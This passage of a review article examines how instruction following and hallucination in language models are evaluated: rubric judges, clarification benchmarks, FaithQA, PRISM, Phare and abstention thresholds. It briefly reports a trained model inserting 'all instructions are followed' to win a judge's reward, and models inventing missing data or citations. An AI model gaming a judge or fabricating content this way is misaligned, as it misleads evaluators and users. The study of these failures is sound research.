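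Using a language model to write the rubrics would be cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues (2026), whom Mehta and colleagues cite, found that the same judge was about 27 points less accurate with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones. Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, has an interest in this finding but did not produce it.

Judges also have biases that a model can exploit. When He and colleagues used rubrics to train a model, it began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge rewarded them. This resembles the filler that raised faithfulness scores in Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments. The team added two criteria to every rubric, that the response contain no odd additions such as self-praise and that it be complete. They report that this solved the problem, but their evidence comes from reading examples, and they published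 no error rate.

A judge may also be biased toward whichever of two responses comes first. Yoon and colleagues compared responses from two training methods and counted a tie whenever the judge's preference changed with the order. Ties made up 213 of 1,500 comparisons, so order changed the verdict in at most 14.2% of them. Rubrics avoid this bias because the judge grades one response at a time, but they do not remove a preference for long responses.

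### Obeying the words and missing the point

The instruction "Post the letter" can be obeyed or disobeyed, but it is not true or false. A rubric turns the conditions for obeying it into true-or-false questions. A puzzle published by the Danish philosopher Alf Ross in 1941 shows why this is harder than it looks. "The letter was posted" entails "The letter was posted or burned". But someone told to post a letter has not been told to post it or burn it, and would not be obeying if they burned it.

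A rubric can similarly accept a useless reply even when every criterion in it follows from the request. If the request is for a note covering the main risks of climbing, the criterion "Does the note mention a risk?" follows from it, since any such note must mention one. But a note that warned only about blisters would also pass.

Instructions also differ in how long they last. In 2004 the linguist Paul Portner proposed that an imperative adds an item to the listener's to-do list, much as an assertion adds to the information speakers share. "Make a karaoke playlist" is finished once the playlist exists, but "keep it family-friendly" still applies when the user asks for five more songs. Anyone writing a rubric for a long conversation has to decide which items are still on the list at the end.

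The wording of a request often leaves open what the user wants. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a user summarises an economics article they are reading in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary would fit the wording of the request but would not help this user. To avoid rewarding such a list, ComplexConstraints' rubric writers read several models' responses before writing a rubric, and restate in their own words what the user wants and why.

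Suppose the user also sets a limit of 100 words, and the model replies with 40 basic words such as "casa" and "perro". The table uses invented criteria to show how tests in the style of four benchmarks might score the reply.

| Style of test | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | At most 100 words | Pass |
| InFoBench | Offers help with Spanish; at most 100 words | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| ComplexConstraints | Suits an advanced learner; comments on the user's summary; at most 100 words | 1 of 3, so a fail |
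| MultiChallenge | Suits an advanced learner | Fail |

InFoBench acknowledges that it concentrates on what instructions explicitly say. But anyone who writes criteria for the intent behind an instruction has to guess that intent, and may guess wrong. If this user wanted help with pronunciation, for example, a rubric that required comments on the summary would fail a good reply.

### Guessing or asking

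A model that is unsure what a user wants can ask, but most rubrics give no credit for asking. A reply that consists only of a question meets almost none of the criteria for the finished work. AdvancedIF avoids prompts with ambiguous intentions, so its scores provide little evidence about whether models choose to ask.

The benchmark Build What I Mean (BWIM) tests it directly. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), a model builds structures from coloured blocks for two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number, as in "Stack three blue blocks, then stack two blocks to the left." A listener would naturally infer that the second stack is blue too. Like an implicature, this inference can be wrong even when everything the speaker said was true.

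Pia and Lisa each give the model 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. The natural inference is right for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but only four of Lisa's. The model receives the intended structure after each attempt, so it can discover this difference. It gains 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for each question it asks.

If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Asking first and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is better when p is below 75%. A builder who knew both speakers would never question Pia and would ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

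The first three columns of figures below are averages from the experiment. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that accuracy covers all 40 instructions.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

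Gemini was far more accurate than GPT-5.1 but earned fewer points, because it lost nearly 60 by asking Pia, whose meaning it could have inferred, for clarification. All three models scored below the 240 points that a builder would earn by always making the natural inference, never asking questions and otherwise building correctly. Asking about every incomplete instruction would earn 280 points, and adapting perfectly to each speaker would earn 340, although nobody could do that from the first instruction.

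In a separate experiment without questions, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4, and the ratings partly reflected the difference between the speakers. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, yet when it could ask questions, its responses to Lisa contained none. An evaluator who measured only confidence would have judged GPT-5.1 more favourably than its behaviour supports.

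People adapted more than the models did. The 40 participants who asked at least one question, half of the full sample, asked in 27.5% of Pia's trials and 37.1% of Lisa's. But they lost no points for asking and received no answers, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the models'. BWIM is also deliberately narrow. Real requests leave out more than colours and numbers, and questions disrupt users more in some cases than in others.

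The models in that experiment are now old. OpenAI's *GPT 6 Astra* page describes a newer model that fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answers could change the outcome, which is roughly what BWIM rewards, but this is the company's description rather than a measurement. On HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice missing information and ask targeted questions, Scale Labs reports scores of 65.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.7% for the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0.

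### When the developer and the user disagree

A developer's instructions may contradict a user's. For example, an online bookshop might use its system prompt to tell a model never to quote competitors' prices, and a customer might then ask what a novel costs at a rival shop. If a rubric included both "answers the customer's question" and "quotes no competitor's price", every possible reply would fail under an all-or-nothing rule. Under an average rule, a reply that quoted the price and one that withheld it would each get half the marks, so graders could not tell from the score which instruction the model had put first.

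The rubric's author therefore has to decide whose instruction takes priority. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has ranked developers' instructions above users' since its first version in 2024. By that standard, the correct reply would withhold the rival's price, and a suitable criterion might be that the model says it can't help with that and offers the shop's own price. The same reply would fail a test based only on the customer's request.

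AdvancedIF's 507 system-prompt conversations test how well a model follows system prompts in general, including those that set style, safety rules and tool use. A response passes if it meets every criterion that applies to the final turn. When two instructions conflict, the annotator resolves the conflict by choosing which criteria to include. The published score doesn't separate these cases from those where the developer and the user want compatible things, so a model could score well and still ignore the system prompt whenever a user contradicts it.

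A user's own messages can also conflict. If a user asks for a formal letter and later says "make it chatty", the later instruction normally replaces the earlier one. But earlier instructions can still apply after a new message. One of the examples He et al. used to train their own judge is a conversation about hiking trails. The rubric for that conversation checks that the model replaced two trails from its previous response and followed formatting rules, such as how to write the times. A later message also doesn't always take priority. In MultiChallenge's self-coherence category, a model fails if it drops a sound earlier answer merely because the user objects, even though it did what the user seemed to want.

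## Measuring factual error and compliance together

One request in the FaithQA dataset is for three European explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. A model might name Juan Sebastián Elcano, Francis Drake and Olivier van Noort. All three made the voyage, so a fact-checker would find no error. But Drake was born in England, so the reply breaks one of the user's conditions. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a hallucination.

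### Intent hallucination

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for cases where a model omits part of a request or responds to something the request doesn't contain. Its benchmark, FaithQA, measures this with 20,068 requests. About 5,000 test omission by asking for lists of facts, stories or poems that meet several conditions. The rest test misinterpretation, mostly by asking the model to analyse three articles when the prompt contains only two. The ideal reply points out that an article is missing and either asks for it or declines.

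To compute the Constraint Score, a language model splits the request into constraints and labels each one mandatory (subject, action, place and time), important (quantities and qualifiers) or optional (anything else, such as exclusions). It then judges whether the reply satisfies each constraint.

Constraint Score = 10 × (weight of satisfied constraints / weight of all constraints)

If mandatory, important and optional constraints have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the explorer request has a total weight of 12. It has three mandatory constraints (European explorers, a voyage round the world, before the 18th century), one important constraint (three names) and one optional constraint (not born in England or Portugal). The list with Drake on it fails only the optional constraint, so it earns 11 of the 12 points and scores 9.2 out of 10. Hao and colleagues treat 9 or more as strong adherence, so a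 high average score can include replies that break an exclusion. They also report the share of replies that score a perfect 10, which would not include this list.

The seven tested models date from 2024. On lists of facts, between 20% and 57% of replies were perfect, but only 4% to 29% were when part of the input was missing. Some models wrote the missing article themselves, and a few of those replies labeled it as hypothetical.

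On 1,000 responses, the Constraint Score was much closer to human grades than a model judge's overall score from 1 to 10 (mean squared error of 0.50 versus 4.72). But the human graders also graded each constraint separately, which gave the Constraint Score an advantage.

### PRISM: four kinds of failure

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also count broken instructions as hallucinations, but they score them separately. Their benchmark has 9,448 items, and they assigned each one in advance to one of four kinds of failure:

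- Knowledge missing: the model lacks the fact, for example because it is recent or private.
- Knowledge error: the model has learned something false or outdated.
- Reasoning error: the model has the facts but combines them wrongly.
- Instruction-following error: the model knows and reasons well enough but breaks an explicit constraint, such as a word limit.

PRISM has four kinds of item, and the hallucination rate for each is 100 minus the score. A forbidden comma can therefore raise a hallucination rate just as a false date can. The overall rate is the average of the four. These are the results for four of the 24 models.

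| Model | Knowledge missing | Knowledge error | Reasoning error | Instruction error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% | 13.8% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.2% | 19.8% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 17.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same average but different weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, made fewer instruction errors than Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 but more knowledge and reasoning errors than Claude.

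Across 24 models, the rankings on knowledge errors and reasoning errors had a correlation of 0.68 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For knowledge errors and instruction errors, the correlation was only 0.26, too weak to distinguish from no relation with so few models. A model's rank on factual questions is therefore a weak predictor of how well it follows instructions.

Improving one ability can damage others. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked maths problems, its error rate on maths fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but knowledge errors rose from 43.2% to 67.0% and instruction errors from 35.3% to 61.9%.

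PRISM's categories describe the items, though, and a model may fail an item for a reason its category doesn't cover. For example, 300 of the instruction items involve mathematical reasoning, so a model could get one wrong because of an arithmetic error.

### One label or two

The best argument for a single label is that breaking an instruction can mislead the reader. Including Drake on the list implies that he meets the user's conditions, so a reader who trusts the reply may conclude that he was born outside England. A summary of an article that the user never supplied is even harder to classify as one kind of failure, because the model has both misread the request and invented content.

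Many broken instructions mislead nobody. A poem with five stanzas instead of four makes no false claim, and the reader can count the stanzas. Evaluators also need to check factual errors and broken instructions against different references. If they merge the two into one score, a model's "hallucination rate" may fall because the model has become better at following instructions such as "avoid commas."

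Two scores are therefore more useful, if one fault can count in both. An evaluator could also count a broken instruction as a hallucination whenever the reply states or implies that it followed the instruction. The list with Drake on it would then lose credit on both scores, and the poem only on compliance.

### How the wording of a request affects accuracy

Instructions can also change how often a model gets its facts wrong. The testing company Giskard measures this in English, French and Spanish with a benchmark called Phare. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used it to test 17 models with questions based partly on satirical articles. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. In the example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the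 two governments.

The team compared 446 prompts with an instruction to be brief and 430 with a neutral instruction. Eleven of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief, by up to 20%. A separate test varied how sure the user sounded about a false or controversial claim, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Ten models were significantly worse at rejecting the claim when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%.

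Some models showed only one of the two effects. All three Claude models were sensitive to brevity but not significantly to confidence, while GPT-4o mini was sensitive to confidence but not to brevity.

These figures do not measure changes in overall accuracy, because the test of false claims counts a refusal as correct. If a question from a satirical article could have a serious answer, any reply that avoids the satirical answer also passes, even if it is wrong.

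Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that brevity does harm because a good rebuttal usually takes more words than a false answer. This may explain the tendency, but a short correction is often possible, such as "No such plan exists."

The figures for brevity and confidence describe models from spring 2025 or earlier. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reports on the benchmark's second version, which added reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months before. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that the user stated explicitly, but had no significant advantage when a leading question contained a subtle false premise.

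### What 369,837 queries can show

Other features of a request may matter too. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for them in 369,837 queries. They call these queries "real-world", but took them from 13 question-answering datasets, several of which consist of exam-style questions.

A language model labelled each query for 17 linguistic features, such as negation and lack of specificity. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of the query. The query counted as safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

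Each answer's score combined a model judge's yes-or-no verdict (60%) with two measures of similarity in wording (40% together), and a score above 0.5 counted as a hallucination. The judge's verdict alone decided every case, because the other two measures could add at most 0.4.

Lack of specificity had the strongest association with risk. Its odds ratio was 2.38, so the odds of falling into a riskier category were more than twice as high for an unspecific query as for a specific one, with the other features held constant. If a specific query had a 20% chance of being risky, a similar but unspecific one would have a chance of about 37%. Complex clauses had an odds ratio of 1.76 and negation 1.36. Queries with a clear, retrievable answer had much lower odds, with a ratio of 0.33.

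Presuppositions made little difference (1.06), but this feature covers both true and false presuppositions, so the result does not contradict the evidence that false ones cause errors.

A company could use a correlation on this scale to decide when a chatbot should search for documents or ask a question before answering. But the correlation doesn't show that rewriting a query would prevent an error, because vague questions might also tend to be about obscure subjects, and the obscurity might cause the errors. The odds ratios above also do not adjust for the dataset or for whether the question was multiple-choice.

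Watson and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing queries that were similar in other respects. They found enough comparable queries for specificity and clause complexity, but not for answerability. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one dataset at a time, and the main associations kept their direction. They still describe the evidence as at best quasi-causal, and it covers only one model and one language, English.

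Phare provides better evidence of causation because its researchers chose the wording themselves, but the comparison still depends on the two groups of prompts containing similar questions. The same experiment is harder to run for specificity because changing "When did the war end?" to "When did the Korean War end?" also changes what counts as a correct answer.

### Requests that no truthful reply can satisfy

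A brief instruction usually leaves room for a true answer, but some requests don't. In Phare's tests of how models use software tools, a tool might require a person's first name, surname and age when the user has given only the names. The model can ask for the age or make one up. Leaving out a required value reduced accuracy more than any other change Le Jeune and colleagues made to these requests, because models tended to invent the missing value.

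Suppose a user asks, "Does marrowleaf tea prevent migraines? Cite five clinical trials." Marrowleaf is an invented plant, and in this example only two trials of it exist. Each citation in the replies below supports one claim about a trial.

| Reply | Does it have five citations? | Hallucinated share of cited claims | Existing trials included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites both trials and invents three more | Yes | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 2 |
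| Cites both trials, plus three real trials of other teas described as trials of marrowleaf | Yes | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 2 |
| Cites both trials and says that there are no others | No | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 2 |
| "I can't give you five trials." | No | Undefined | 0 of 2 |

An IFEval-style program that only counted citations would pass the first two replies and fail the honest ones. HalluHard, which checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim, would favour the third reply. Both the third and fourth replies would be acceptable by the standard FaithQA applies to missing articles, because each points out that the request can't be met. FACTS Grounding also requires a reply to address the request, so if the prompt supplied the two trial reports, the third reply would probably pass and the fourth fail.

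If only two trials existed, a rubric with the criteria "cites five trials" and "every citation is accurate" would have the same flaw as the bookshop's. No truthful reply could meet both criteria, and a reply that invented three trials would get the same mark as one that said there were only two. Changing the first criterion to "cites five trials, or cites all that exist and says so" could fix this.

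Length limits more often force a model to leave something out. Suppose a medicine is safe for most adults but dangerous in pregnancy, and a user asks, "Is it safe? Answer in one word." "Yes" omits the danger, and "No" is wrong for most people. "Usually" is true and obeys the limit, but doesn't say who is at risk. All three answers would pass a word count. A checklist of vital facts that included the pregnancy risk would mark it as missing from all three, even though no one-word answer could explain it.

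An evaluator can avoid penalising models for failing an impossible task by checking that at least one reply could satisfy every criterion. Impossible requests are still worth including because users make them, but the evaluator has to decide beforehand what a good reply would be.

### "Answer only if you are 75% sure"

Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics state a confidence threshold in the prompt. To follow the threshold, a model must estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success.

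A poor score doesn't show whether a model misjudged its confidence or failed to follow the abstention rule. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and are told to answer only when they are more than 75% confident. A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. One model correctly identifies its doubtful answers but ignores the rule. It answers everything, gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and scores −60. The other follows the rule but is overconfident. It abstains on 40 questions, gets 30 right and 30 wrong, and also scores −60.

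Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured both how often models abstain and how well they follow a stated threshold, using four small open models, each at three stages of training. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did.

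Without the extra line, the higher threshold even reduced abstentions by 5.5 points. Some models abstained on a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. The worst model did this on 40% of questions.

Moon then told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, so they did not have to estimate this themselves. If an answer is 80% likely to be correct, for example, a model should give it when the threshold is 75% and abstain when the threshold is 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so a large part of their problem was failing to follow the rule.

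Larger models do better. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four of them, including GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence, measured before they had the option to abstain, predicted when they later abstained. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, boosting the internal activity associated with confidence made the model abstain less, and suppressing it made the model abstain more. The models also abstained more when the instructions set a higher confidence threshold for answering.

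The models did not follow the threshold exactly, however. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model that followed the rule should have answered every question.

An evaluator who wants to measure self-knowledge alone can use a program, rather than the model, to decide when to abstain. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was correct, converted that judgement into a probability using questions with known answers, and used a program to apply the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the program clearly beat the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" instruction when the conversion used the same set of questions as the test. With a threshold of 75%, it did worse than the models' own decisions when Moon based the conversion on one set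 of factual questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA.
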